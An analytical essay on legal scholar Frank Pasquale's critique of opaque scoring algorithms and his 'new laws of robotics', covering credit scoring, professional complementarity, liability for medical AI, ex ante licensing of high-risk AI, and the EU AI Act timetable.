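# Frank Pasquale's New Laws of Robotics and His Critique of Unaccountable AI

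## Secret algorithms and Pasquale's idea of accountability

Frank Pasquale is an American legal scholar who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms, and the firms and agencies that use them to judge people. His work covers health law, privacy, finance and search engines. He taught at Seton Hall University, the University of Maryland and Brooklyn Law School before becoming a professor at Cornell Tech and Cornell Law School in 2023. According to Singapore Management University's profile *Frank Pasquale*, he served on the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society (2014–16), the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (2019–21), where he chaired the privacy subcommittee, and the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2022–24). In *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale*, a 2020 interview on the podcast Money on the Left, he recalled that when his mother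 worked as a car-rental reservations clerk, her managers could listen to her calls without her knowing when. He said such memories influenced his later work on privacy.

Pasquale makes most of his argument in two books. *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about the secrecy around scoring, ranking and trading systems, and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is about which work machines should do and who is responsible for them. In this debate, an algorithm is a set of coded rules that turns data into a result such as a score, rank or recommendation. Accountability means that an identifiable person or firm has a duty to explain a system's decisions, respond to challenges and repair harm.

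### The black box and the one-way mirror

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) starts from two meanings of "black box". It can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Pasquale thinks people now live with both, because firms and governments record what people do, then turn the records into scores and watch lists by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. He also compares the arrangement to a one-way mirror, and told Money on the Left that this was in a way the better metaphor. It fits his objection that large institutions keep their secrets while ordinary people lose the ability to keep any, though he accepts that some secrets are legitimate, such as the signs that airport security staff look for.

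The book traces this imbalance through reputation, search and finance. Pasquale explains the division in a 2018 interview with Guo and Levin, also titled *The Black Box Society*. Reputation, he says, is how society knows a person, search is how a person knows society, and finance determines who can mobilize people and resources. A bad credit score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars with no full explanation of how the lender's supplier calculated it. When videos from YouTube, which Google owns, rank first in Google's video search, nobody outside the company can tell whether they are the best results or Google is favoring its own business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, large financial firms carried liabilities that nobody seemed able to estimate.

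Much of the book's originality lies in its account of where opacity comes from. Pasquale argues that firms often create it themselves. They lock information away, legally bind those who know it to silence, and may hand over 30 million pages when an investigator still gets through. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that people could undo it. He is replying to Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, who held that no central authority could gather the knowledge it would need to steer an economy well, and to Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who called modern markets "unredeemably opaque". If they are right, regulators have good reason to stay out.

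Pasquale argues that much of this secrecy depends on law. A prediction about who will repay a loan has commercial value only while it stays exclusive, and it stays exclusive because the state will act against anyone who discloses it without permission. Trade secrecy protects the scoring formula. State secrecy covers watch lists, and it also covered the emergency lending of 2008. Journalists did not uncover the full scale of that lending until late 2011, after Congress had passed its financial reform. Because government already protects firms that keep secrets, Pasquale does not accept that he is asking it to intrude on a private market.

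In his review of *The Black Box Society*, Alan Rubel found the book's scope impressive but asked whether the black boxes in its three domains have anything in common besides obscurity. His doubt is fair, because different black boxes need different remedies. A borrower with a false entry on file needs the right to correct it, while a bank with hidden debts needs a supervisor, and the metaphor does not help much in choosing between them.

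### A late payment after a hurricane

Pasquale's best example of a moral choice presented as a technical one concerns Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. He told Money on the Left that some members of Congress wanted credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing records, to disregard late payments by residents within about 80 miles of the city. He said the bureaus refused, arguing that scoring was "an objective science" with no room for morals.

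A credit score treats past behavior as evidence of future behavior, and someone has to decide which behavior counts. A seemingly neutral rule that weighs every missed payment alike treats a family whose house has washed away the same as a borrower who ignored the bill. Consumer Reports (2005) relayed consumer groups' argument that a missed payment after a hurricane showed no unwillingness to pay and could not predict future default. That argument is about accuracy, and a statistician might dispute it, since people who have lost their homes and jobs may well default more often. If they do, the moral question becomes harder to avoid, because repayment data cannot settle whether people should pay more for credit because a hurricane hit them.

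Accounts from the time differ from Pasquale's on both the request and the refusal. Consumers Union's *Request to Equifax to generate and post a “pre-Hurricane” FICO score* (2005), a letter that six other groups joined, asked the bureau to preserve each victim's score from before the storm and show it to lenders, a narrower request than deleting late payments. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in a post on TeachPrivacy, quoted news reports that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO formula, supported the plan, while Equifax, Experian and TransUnion declined. Equifax said that a second score might breach federal credit law and might confuse lenders and consumers, and that some lenders used other scores anyway. None of these reasons is a claim of objective science, and Pasquale's version, which he gave from memory fifteen years later, is best read as his interpretation of the refusal.

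The interpretation is still partly right. The bureaus defended the ordinary rule without arguing that it was fair to storm victims. They also offered an alternative, a code that lenders could attach to a late payment to mark it as disaster-related, and so conceded that such payments could be treated differently. Lenders now use these codes widely. *Disaster Flags* (2025) found that lenders rarely used them before Katrina and that their use grew tenfold in 2017, the year of Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, although 88% of the flags stay on an account for six months or less. About 68 million American consumers had a flag on their credit reports between 2015 and 2024. Pasquale therefore makes the industry seem more fixed than it is, but he is right that the underlying issue is who decides when an excuse counts.

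### Rights against a score

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014), a law review article Pasquale wrote with Danielle Keats Citron, then his colleague at Maryland, also used credit scoring as its test case. Its evidence against the scores is uneven. The best is a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus. (FICO scores run from 300 to 850.) The bureaus may hold different records on the same person, so the gap does not prove any one formula arbitrary, but it does mean that a loan's price can depend on which bureau's score the lender uses. The story of a homeowner who lost 40 points after demanding proof of who owned his mortgage comes from a blog and is much weaker evidence.

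Citron and Pasquale also describe a feedback loop in which a low score makes borrowing more expensive, the added expense makes default more likely, and a default then appears to confirm the score. To that extent, the score helps cause the default it predicts, so its owner must justify it by more than its accuracy.

Their remedy borrows from due process, the American constitutional principle that government must give people notice and a hearing before it acts against them. They concede that the principle does not bind credit bureaus, which are private, and ask legislators and regulators to apply its values anyway. The safeguards differ by stage:

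- When a firm gathers data on more than 2,000 people, each of them should be able to inspect the data, dispute errors and learn where the data came from.
- When it calculates scores, the method should be public by default, with closed expert review where a trade secret merits protection.
- When it passes a score on, it should notify the person.
- When an employer, insurer or health care provider uses a score in a decision, the system behind it should need a license and face audits.

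The most concrete proposal is for audits by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which would see the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would run hypothetical cases through the system to look for bias. For individuals, Citron and Pasquale want an audit trail, a record that no one can alter of the correlations and inferences behind each score. Someone who was denied a loan could then find the mistaken inference and contest it. If the company insisted on secrecy, a neutral expert could read the trail on that person's behalf. Citron and Pasquale would also let consumers see how a decision would affect their score before they make it, which they cannot do at present. For example, a woman with a bill thirty days overdue might have to choose between taking a costly payday loan now and earning the money through overtime in forty days. She could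 wait if another month's delay would lower her credit score by five points, but she might prefer the loan if it would lower her score by a hundred.

The industry usually replies that people who know the formula will game it. Citron and Pasquale partly agree: if word spread that four credit accounts was the ideal number, desperate borrowers would arrange to have four. But they answer that most signs of good credit are expensive to fake, and that a confidential FTC review would give borrowers no information they could exploit. The second answer is stronger because it holds even for signs that are easy to fake.

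### When disclosure changes little

Another objection is that firms can disclose a great deal without making anyone better informed. Since 2003, for example, American law has required credit bureaus to reveal scores for a fee, along with up to four "key factors". But factors such as "too many revolving accounts" appear even for people with high scores, and the bureau need not explain how much each one mattered. Banks responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. Exposure also does firms little harm when penalties are small. Pasquale cites a $22.5 million fine on Google, which the FTC presented as a record and which he estimates equaled about four hours of the company's revenue.

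In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale says repeatedly that transparency "is not enough" and treats it as a step toward intelligibility, a condition in which independent reviewers can understand how an important decision was made. If companies respond to disclosure requirements by adding complexity, he wants regulators to limit it, and he suggests that a transaction too complex to explain to outsiders may be too complex to permit. This works well against a prospectus that lawyers have deliberately padded. It is harder to apply to machine learning, where a model can be difficult to explain because of how it learns from data, even when nobody intends to hide anything. Citron and Pasquale ask that scoring systems be as understandable to regulators as to the firm's own engineers, which helps little if the engineers cannot explain the model either. Their test cases would still be useful, because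 an examiner can compare how the system treats different applicants without reading its internal logic.

By 2018 Pasquale wanted to go further. He told Guo and Levin that in the book he had balanced firms' trade secrets against the public's right to know, but his advice now was to "forget about trade secrecy" in any ranking or rating of people. He credited the economist Darrick Hamilton, who wanted credit algorithms to be publicly owned and open to political dispute. He contrasted Hamilton with the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, who hoped that more data and better algorithms would bring more people into the financial system. Pasquale now favored laws that would settle which data a lender may use and who should get a chance. This was a change of degree, since both the article and the book had already suggested a "public option", a scoring or financial service under public control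 that would compete with private ones. He explained the change mostly by politics, saying that after Donald Trump's election he no longer believed a later government would build on modest reforms.

### Mending a system or refusing it

Pasquale also moves from how well a system works to who should control it in *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, a post for the LPE Project, a network of scholars of law and political economy. He divides research and activism into two waves. People in the first wave improve existing algorithms, while those in the second ask whether anyone should use them at all and, if so, who governs them.

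First-wave researchers found that many facial recognition systems identified minority faces poorly, and tried to raise their accuracy to the level for majority faces. Second-wave critics asked why anyone would want to be recognized more easily by a system that police or governments often use for oppression. They would ban facial recognition, or license it only for socially productive uses. With mental health apps, a first-wave reviewer checks whether the language data covers people with different accents and ways of presenting themselves, while a second-wave critic asks whether the app is displacing trained therapists with cheaper, more limited software.

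Pasquale regards the waves as largely complementary for now, because early studies of bias alert the public and resistance to deployment allows time for repairs. He expects clashes later, but his own example suggests they are close. Adding more minority faces to a database lowers the error rate but also extends the reach of the system that second-wave critics want to stop. The post offers no test for what makes a use "socially productive", so whoever grants the license must make the hardest decisions. Public control does not settle them either. The Australian government ran "robodebt", an automated scheme for pursuing welfare recipients over alleged debts, and the LPE Project post lists its partial reversal among the first wave's successes.

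### From Asimov's laws to Pasquale's

*New Laws of Robotics* takes up the second-wave question for AI in general. Its title is a response to the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

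Pasquale, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from the book, finds these hard to apply. Self-driving cars could prevent thousands of deaths and put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and Asimov's first law does not settle whether the lost jobs count as harm. Pasquale proposes four laws of his own:

1. AI should complement professionals, making their skill more valuable, and should not replace them.
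2. AI should not counterfeit humanity by passing for a person or feigning human feeling.
3. AI should not intensify zero-sum arms races, in which each side spends more to gain on the other and the total to be won does not grow.
4. AI must always indicate who created it, who controls it and who owns it.

Asimov imagined his laws as part of the robot's own programming. Pasquale objected, speaking to Money on the Left, that this leaves open who writes the program and who enforces it. His four laws are for the people who build and run the machines, and he wants legislatures, regulators and courts to apply them.

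## Why AI should complement professionals rather than replace them

Pasquale's first law is "Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals, not replace them." The alternative is substitution, in which the machine does the professional's job. *The Price of Autonomy* (Pasquale, 2024), an article on medical liability, illustrates the difference with software for ordering prescriptions. The software complements a doctor if it warns her about a possible interaction between two drugs, but substitutes for her if it stops her from prescribing them together.

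Pasquale admits that the distinction between complementing and replacing workers can blur. Cruise control, automatic transmission and blind-spot warnings each make a truck driver's job easier, until further software replaces the driver. He thinks the difference may also become one of degree in some routine parts of medicine.

### Where the line falls

The law protects only professionals, so its scope depends on who counts as one. *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, Squitieri's review of the book, found no clear definition, only a working one that includes many unionized workers as well as doctors and lawyers. Squitieri concluded that, in practice, the test is whether the job is a fulfilling vocation. Pasquale told Money on the Left that a 1964 article, "The Professionalization of Everyone?", inspired him. Ideally, he said, the work that remains for people will offer the job security, education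 and responsibility that professionals have now.

Outside the professions, Pasquale would give machines "dangerous or degrading work", provided that the people now doing it receive fair pay and a route into other roles. His slides for the book's launch in September 2020, *New Laws of Robotics* (Pasquale, 2020), name manufacturing, logistics, transport, mining and agriculture as sectors to automate quickly. But in an interview published the same month, Pasquale and Vaheesan's *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he imagined workers in logistics, cleaning, agriculture and mining forming unions and professions of their own. These positions are compatible if those workers only want a say in how automation proceeds, but not if professional status brings the protection of the first law, because miners could then avoid replacement by organizing.

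Pasquale compares butchery with child care: "Robotic meatcutters make sense; robotic day care gives us pause." He leaves the reason open, asking whether the pause is Luddism or wisdom about childhood. The worker's status cannot explain it, since a butcher may love the trade and day care staff rarely have a professional's pay or standing. Danger explains part of the difference, but the nature of the service explains more. A customer gets the same chop whoever cuts it, while much of what a day care center provides is an adult's attention. Many jobs fall between the two. Pasquale discussed a Japanese hotel where robots check in guests, carry bags and clean rooms, and said he had no answer. One society might automate its hotels entirely, he said, and another might keep unionized staff for their local knowledge.

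His case for the law rests on four claims:

- Professional work includes value judgments that data does not settle.
- Professions give power to front-line workers, while replacement concentrates it in the few firms with enough data and capital.
- Meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the governance of communities.
- Licensing, payment and liability rules already steer automation, so its course is a political choice.

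### Judgments that data does not settle

In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an essay that preceded the book, Pasquale describes two habits of thought behind plans to replace teachers and doctors. Reductionism breaks a job into tasks and treats each task as a response to data. Functionalism treats anything that produces the required result as an adequate replacement for the person who produced it. Both assume that people agree on what the result should be.

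His main counterexample is a patient with advanced heart failure. Without open-heart surgery she will probably die within three months, and with it she has a 10 percent chance of surviving for another eleven months. Pasquale asks whether refusing the surgery becomes the obvious choice at a 5 percent chance of nine months, or at a 2 percent chance of five. He says he would refuse at that point, but patients with other values might not.

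Attempts to standardize care have the same problem. Doctors have written at least five guidelines for treating congestive heart failure. Once lawyers began citing such guidelines in malpractice suits, doctors who usually worked for the defense wrote permissive ones, and those who worked for plaintiffs wrote strict ones. Surgeons can also game outcome measures. If a hospital judges them by thirty-day survival, they can turn away the very sick or keep a patient on a ventilator until day thirty-one. An engineer who trains an AI system on records of these outcomes has to adopt someone's definition of success.

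These cases show that the patient's values should count, but not that a doctor must ask about them, since software can also explain the odds and ask what the patient wants. Pasquale answers that nobody can predict every visit at which values will matter, so a clinic that removes doctors from routine care will miss some of those visits. This assumes that software would not recognize such visits, and better software could prove that wrong. He has another answer that does not depend on the software's quality. In the launch slides, he observes that people mark the importance of certain decisions, such as whether to prolong a life or send a disruptive child out of class, by insisting that a human take direct responsibility for them. In a 2020 interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine Commonweal, he said that an AI judge could hand down sentences but would lack legitimacy because it would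 not understand their impact.

Cannon (2020), in *What Robots Can Do*, a transhumanist's reply to that interview, calls this prejudice. He argues that software also has a physical body and needs resources to pursue its goals, so machine intelligence differs from human intelligence only in degree and may one day have emotions. Pasquale holds that a robot's apparent feelings come from programming that could have been different, while nobody can program people not to mind neglect. In the last chapters of his book, he draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people belong to a society, a culture and a history in a way that robots do not. Howard (2021), in *Frank Pasquale. New Laws of Robotics*, a set of slides on those chapters, notes that this argument does not rely on an inner property such as consciousness. Howard replies that any two people also differ in this respect, and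 that the difference does not settle which roles machines should hold. The objection is sound, but it does little to weaken Pasquale's case. Pasquale told Joseph that people will decide whether to license robots as nurses, and to argue against licensing them he needs good reasons, not proof that no machine could ever qualify.

### Meta-expertise and the spread of power

Building a machine that replaces doctors takes immense amounts of data and money, and few firms have both. Pasquale told Joseph that a wider range of developers can make tools that assist doctors, and that they are more likely to be the doctors' partners than their bosses. Professionals in the workplace can also object to a bad tool. He gave Money on the Left the example of a teachers' union resisting a system that photographs every student's face each second to measure attentiveness.

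In the same interview, Pasquale criticized what he calls meta-experts, mostly economists and engineers who claim to know how every other kind of expert should work. (The term is not in the book; he was developing it for a handbook on expertise.) He traced this attitude to the law and economics movement at the University of Chicago, where Richard Posner wanted courts to decide accident cases by working out which incentives would best prevent harm, without asking who had behaved wrongly. Some scholars now propose using AI to extend this approach through personalized law. In Pasquale's illustration, an algorithm might limit an inexperienced driver to 40 miles an hour and let a better one drive at 75.

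Pasquale's most useful point is that people who sell automation have a reason to redefine a field to fit their product. Counseling is easier to automate if everyone accepts that it means cognitive behavioral therapy, a relatively structured method. Law is easier to automate without appeals or explanations. A company can then report that its machine matches professionals at a job the company has narrowed. But Pasquale's argument is partly about motive, and a company's claims about its product can be true even if it profits from them.

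Pasquale's reply to Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson has a similar limit. The two MIT professors hold that data and algorithms usually beat expert judgment, and one of their examples is a six-variable model that predicted the Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term better than 83 legal experts did. Pasquale fairly objects that they don't say how many studies point the other way. He also points out that experts supplied the data and the algorithms, but a doctor who helped build a good diagnostic system need not be present at every diagnosis.

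Using AI to complement professionals does not guarantee that power will spread, either. If ten thousand doctors consult the same model, they all depend on the company that makes it. Professionals keep their independence only if they can examine their tools and overrule them. Pasquale similarly argued in *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (Robohub, 2016), an early statement of his position, that doctors should be able to inspect the data that goes into medical software and restrict the settings in which it operates. Squitieri sees a different risk of concentration in Pasquale's approach to enforcement. Pasquale warns against a monoculture of professional judgment but relies on federal regulators for enforcement, although American states do much to shape professional duties and could try different rules.

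### Professions as cartels

Critics of licensing say that it lets professionals keep competitors out and charge more. Critics on the right add that the buyer of a service should define it, while those on the left suspect an elite of hoarding knowledge. Pasquale conceded to Money on the Left that some licensing is unnecessary. He argued that licensing spread largely because union membership had fallen so low that workers needed another way to defend their wages. He also argued that it brings together qualified people who can set standards. In the liability article, Pasquale cites research by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim, who found that consumers gained substantial protection when American workers organized themselves into professions in the early twentieth century.

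Wages explain why workers want licenses, but not why patients should pay for them. Consumer protection does give patients a reason, and it justifies licensing surgeons more than florists because a bad surgeon can kill a client. In the interview with Vaheesan, Pasquale proposes more broadly raising less protected workers to the standard of better protected ones, for example by giving nurses something like the job security of professors. But Pasquale and Vaheesan also concede that a teacher who opposed educational AI only to keep a salary would have no better case than the drivers of horse-drawn buggies had against the car.

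Professionals do not always protect the quality of their own work. *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book's discussion of medicine, describes how American radiologists began sending scans to remote "nighthawk" services to avoid night shifts. This put pressure on hospitals to find the cheapest reader, even where closer contact between radiologists and the rest of the medical team would have served patients better. The example supports Pasquale's claim that organization matters more than technology, but it weakens his case for trusting professions to protect quality.

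### People with no professional to consult

For someone who cannot get a doctor's appointment, the alternative to an app may be no care at all. In Robohub, Pasquale granted that automated services may make health care and legal advice more accessible, but warned that many are not good enough. He cited Federal Trade Commission settlements with firms that had claimed, without sufficient evidence, that their software could help detect skin cancer from photographs of moles.

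His deeper worry is a tiered health system. Insurers could sell cheaper plans that offer "last year's medicine at last year's prices", and patients on those plans would probably be the first to receive purely automated diagnoses. Pasquale argues that this would eventually hurt wealthier patients too, because researchers learn from medical records, and they learn less about how well a new treatment works when fewer people receive it. He would rather have the public pay for everyone to see a professional.

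In a footnote to *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale accepts that governments of countries short of doctors may reject his strict liability rules for medical AI: "if there is no viable human alternative, why discourage direct access to a machine?" The same reasoning applies in rich countries, where some people have no viable human alternative because they lack insurance or live far from a clinic. Universal public funding would meet their needs, but until it arrives, a rule that discourages stand-alone medical AI does the most harm to patients with the least access to other care.

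### Paying for labor-intensive services

A factory can keep raising its output per worker, but a teacher or nurse can look after only so many people. Their wages still have to keep pace with wages elsewhere, so their services grow more expensive relative to goods. Economists call this the cost disease, and it makes replacing professionals with AI tempting. Pasquale has long disliked the phrase. *From Cost Disease To Cost Cure*, a public talk (Pasquale, 2018), presented human services as a benefit to the economy rather than a drain on it, and chapter 7 of *New Laws of Robotics* develops the case.

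Pasquale takes one reply from William Baumol, a founder of the theory. According to Pasquale, Baumol was arguing by 2012 that developed economies with reasonable growth could afford to spend a rising share of their income on such services, and that cheap technologies of pollution and destruction were a much greater threat. This is the best of Pasquale's answers, but it depends on rapid automation elsewhere, because rising output from factories and farms makes the nurses affordable.

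Pasquale also points out that when doctors, teachers and police officers earn less, they buy less from everyone else. But the same is true of butchers and truck drivers, whom he is willing to replace, so a government cannot use this argument to decide which jobs to protect.

Pasquale would fund the services with public money. In *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, an economist's review of the book, Chappe reports that Pasquale is sympathetic to a universal basic income but fears that a poorly planned one would raise prices and displace public services, problems that a federal job guarantee might avoid. Pasquale generally supports modern monetary theory, which holds that a government with its own currency is limited by inflation, not by the size of its deficit. Chappe, writing in May 2021 as fears of American inflation grew, thought that spending might reach this limit before it reached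 the scale Pasquale wants. The problem is especially serious in the sectors Pasquale chose. A government can create money much faster than it can train nurses, so a sudden expansion of care would bid up the wages of existing nurses.

### How law already steers automation

Pasquale's best-supported claim is that the course of automation depends on institutional decisions. Insurers decide whether to pay for an AI diagnosis, medical boards set the minimum standard of practice, and federal subsidies influence what young doctors learn. Malpractice law can slow the adoption of AI by scaring some doctors into doing what their colleagues do, but Pasquale expects that once AI diagnosis is good enough, a doctor who fails to use it will be committing malpractice. Regulators can also require that a professional be available when a machine is used. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved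 Sedasys, a machine that sedates patients for procedures such as colonoscopies, but only for places where a professional trained in general anesthesia was immediately available.

Pasquale would use liability law to favor AI that complements professionals. If a tool assists a doctor, an injured patient would have to prove that its maker was negligent. If a system replaces the doctor, its makers and sellers would face strict liability, which means paying for preventable harm even when they were not at fault. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues instead that once a machine is safer than a reasonable person, its supplier should be liable only for negligence. Pasquale replies that good average performance can hide harm to groups left out of the training data. Under Abbott's rule, those patients might receive no compensation because the system had met the general standard of care. This is a strong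 reply, and it applies however capable the average system becomes.

The scheme also gives vendors a reason to keep a human in place for show. Pasquale notes that manufacturers may want a person "in the loop" partly to deflect blame, and that courts have tended to hold a device's operator, rather than its maker, responsible. He therefore wants patients to be able to sue the makers of assistive tools as well. Courts would still have to distinguish a doctor who exercises judgment from one who approves several hundred machine decisions a day.

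### When the machine does the job better

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. As that deadline arrived, Ben Shneiderman reviewed Pasquale's book in *Humanizing Automation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He acknowledged studies in which computers spotted breast cancers more accurately than radiologists, but argued that radiologists do much more than search for tumors. Both men had a point, because a machine can do better than radiologists at one task without being able to do their whole job.

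Surgeons already perform over 80 percent of prostate operations with robotic instruments that they control from a console, which is complementarity in Pasquale's sense. In 2016 researchers showed that an autonomous robot could stitch a pig's intestine better than human surgeons, though a surgeon still had to make the incision, take out the bowel and line up the pieces. By 2022 a newer version of the robot completed more than 83 percent of the suturing task on its own, while a human operator chose or approved its plans and watched for missed stitches.

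Pasquale recommends that professionals work with machines, so comparing a machine with an unaided surgeon does not test his proposal. If the pair does better than either alone, his law does not harm patients. If doctors wrongly overrule the machine more often than they catch its mistakes, patients would be safer with the machine alone. And if tired doctors defer to it, a tendency researchers call automation bias, they add expense without making patients safer. Which of these happens may vary by task and change as the systems improve. Pasquale's remark to Vaheesan in 2020 that no AI was "anywhere near the competence of the median teacher" predates ChatGPT by two years and is weak support for his argument now.

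Economists have also become less sure that the most human work is the safest. In a working paper reported by Fortune (2026), Pascual Restrepo of Yale disputes the common assumption that creative, deeply human jobs are the ones that will survive. If he is right, anyone who values such jobs will need law or public money to keep them, as Pasquale proposes. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) focus on the value of expertise rather than the number of jobs, and consider futures ranging from gradual automation to a complete end to the need for human labor. Their approach suggests a harder test for complementarity, which is whether workers' expertise keeps its value. A nurse may keep her job and use an excellent diagnostic tool, yet find that anyone with the same tool can do most of what she trained for. By Pasquale's definition, the tool has not complemented her, because her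 skill has lost value.

Some of Pasquale's claims would fail if AI came to outperform professionals across their whole job. He could no longer say that software misses the moments when a patient's values matter, or that doctors are needed to catch its errors. His claim about power would grow stronger, because owners of better machines would control more. Meaningful work would still matter to the professionals who do it, and legislatures could still choose whether to replace them. But these reasons for keeping professionals would have to outweigh worse results for patients, and few people would accept a higher risk of death so that surgeons could have fulfilling work.

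Pasquale leaves room for replacement in medicine. He writes that machines should help physicians and not replace them "for the short to medium term". If a system that replaces physicians has a record clearly at least as good as existing care, he would have the government pay the damages it causes or provide its makers with cheap insurance. He concedes less in education. He would reject locking students in a room with a computer program until they mastered the material, even if their test scores beat those from ordinary lessons, because good teachers also show their students how to discuss, deliberate and lead.

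## Licensing AI before release and barring machines from posing as humans

The liability rules that Pasquale proposes for medical AI apply only after a patient has been harmed. He also wants high-risk AI in general to be licensed before release, which extends the licensing that he and Citron proposed for scoring systems. He has developed this idea mostly with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a data protection scholar at Leiden University. Unlike fines, lawsuits and recalls, which are ex post remedies that follow harm, ex ante licensing requires a developer to prove a system acceptable before releasing it.

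### Why fines and lawsuits come too late

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, would keep ex post remedies, such as fines and lawsuits, but not rely on them alone. Regulators usually have far less money than the firms they supervise, and small fines do not deter those firms. A lawsuit may take years to set a precedent while the AI system continues to affect people. Some injuries are too serious for money to repair.

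Malgieri and Pasquale's most original argument concerns products that people come to depend on. In early 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or partner, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both orders were warranted but say that many users suffered emotional distress. A regulator that finds a popular app unlawful may therefore harm people whether it removes the app or leaves it available.

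The evidence for this is thin. One of the press reports they cite is about users who lost Replika's erotic role-play when the company changed the app, so it is better evidence of how attached users become than of what the Italian order did. Licensing would not remove the dilemma. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licenses might need renewal, and a regulator who refused to renew one would face the same distressed users. But this would happen less often if the worst products never reached the market.

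They also doubt that informed consent can adequately protect people. Nobody with a job and a family can check what thousands of firms are doing, and a notice means little once every new car contains AI. Consent also does not protect third parties, since a buyer might choose a self-driving car that would swerve into a crowd to save its driver.

Malgieri and Pasquale would require a firm to justify its system, not just explain it. An explanation gives the reasons a system produced a result, while a justification gives evidence that the result is accurate, lawful and fair. An employer could explain exactly how a hiring program works without showing that anyone should use it. This requirement would turn the second-wave question of whether to use a system at all into a legal procedure.

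### Unlawful until proven otherwise

A firm may generally release an AI system unless a law forbids it, and a regulator who suspects wrongdoing has to find the evidence. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) propose reversing this with a rule they call "unlawfulness by default". A developer would assess the risks of its own system and certify the result. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would have to apply to a strict regulator, such as a data protection agency, and would bear the burden of proof. In the 2023 article, they add that the public should be able to read the justification or a summary of it, and that regulators could require regular audits.

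A developer can avoid the regulator at the first step by underrating its own risks. The 2023 article reduces this problem by borrowing the European Union's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. But the article is inconsistent about scope, because elsewhere it proposes applying the same principles to every AI system before sale.

Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the most troubling practices of the largest firms and extend the rules gradually, if at all, to smaller ones. They suggest that a provider might have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than a million people. This makes the plan easier to administer but weakens the case for it. By then the system has already been released and some people may depend on it, so the regulator would face the same choice as the Italian authority.

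Prior approval has precedents in Europe. Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Italy required its data protection authority to approve the processing of sensitive data, and France had a similar system for genetic and biometric data. These systems show that prior approval is legally possible, but the GDPR has no such general requirement, and Europe's decision to move away from it is not encouraging for AI licensing.

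### Five tests for software that scores voices

Pasquale told Joseph in 2020 that employers were already hiring and firing people on the basis of AI analysis of their voices. Suppose a company sells software that listens to recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's likely success from 0 to 100. To get a license, it would have to pass five tests. Malgieri and Pasquale name the tests without defining each one, but their discussion of the GDPR's principles suggests how four of them would apply:

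- **Security:** The company shows that outsiders cannot steal the recordings or tamper with the scores.
- **Non-discrimination:** It shows that a foreign accent or a stammer does not lower the score of an equally able applicant.
- **Accuracy:** It shows that the recordings are correct and that the scores actually predict performance in the job.
- **Correctability:** It gives applicants a way to contest a score, for example after a bad phone connection, and to have a person review it.

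The remaining test is appropriateness, which software could fail even if it passed the other four. Malgieri and Pasquale explain this test mainly through examples. Researchers found that people who searched the web extensively for information about Parkinson's disease had shown distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, too slight for a human to notice. Malgieri and Pasquale would let health care providers infer the disease from such tremors to offer early diagnosis and support, but would forbid this to anyone who meant to discriminate. If the voice software detected early signs of illness, making it more accurate would only help employers reject sick applicants more reliably.

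Discrimination law might already forbid that, so a better test case is software that predicts from an applicant's voice the lowest salary she would accept. It might be equally accurate for every group, keep its data safe and correct its mistakes promptly. A regulator could still decide that employers should not have that information. Malgieri and Pasquale reason similarly about facial recognition, which they might allow for finding terrorists but not for ticketing speeders, where its use would be disproportionate.

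These examples make the idea clear but do not supply a rule. One regulator might think voices should never count in hiring and refuse every license application, while another might license the software for hiring radio announcers. The appropriateness test gives licensing most of its power, but it also leaves regulators the most discretion.

### How the EU AI Act compares

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the closest existing law to what Malgieri and Pasquale want. They called the draft a "timid" form of ex ante regulation and objected that it required assessments only for listed high-risk uses, did not mention fairness, and kept the developer's justification confidential.

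They overstated the outside checking when they described the draft as a form of administrative pre-authorization. A company that sells hiring software assesses its own product. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies this rule to seven of the Act's eight categories of high-risk use, including employment. Under "internal control", the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documents, with no role for a notified body, the Act's term for an independent assessor. Notified bodies have a role mainly in biometrics, the remaining category.

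Even these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces |
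| August 2, 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit |
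| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

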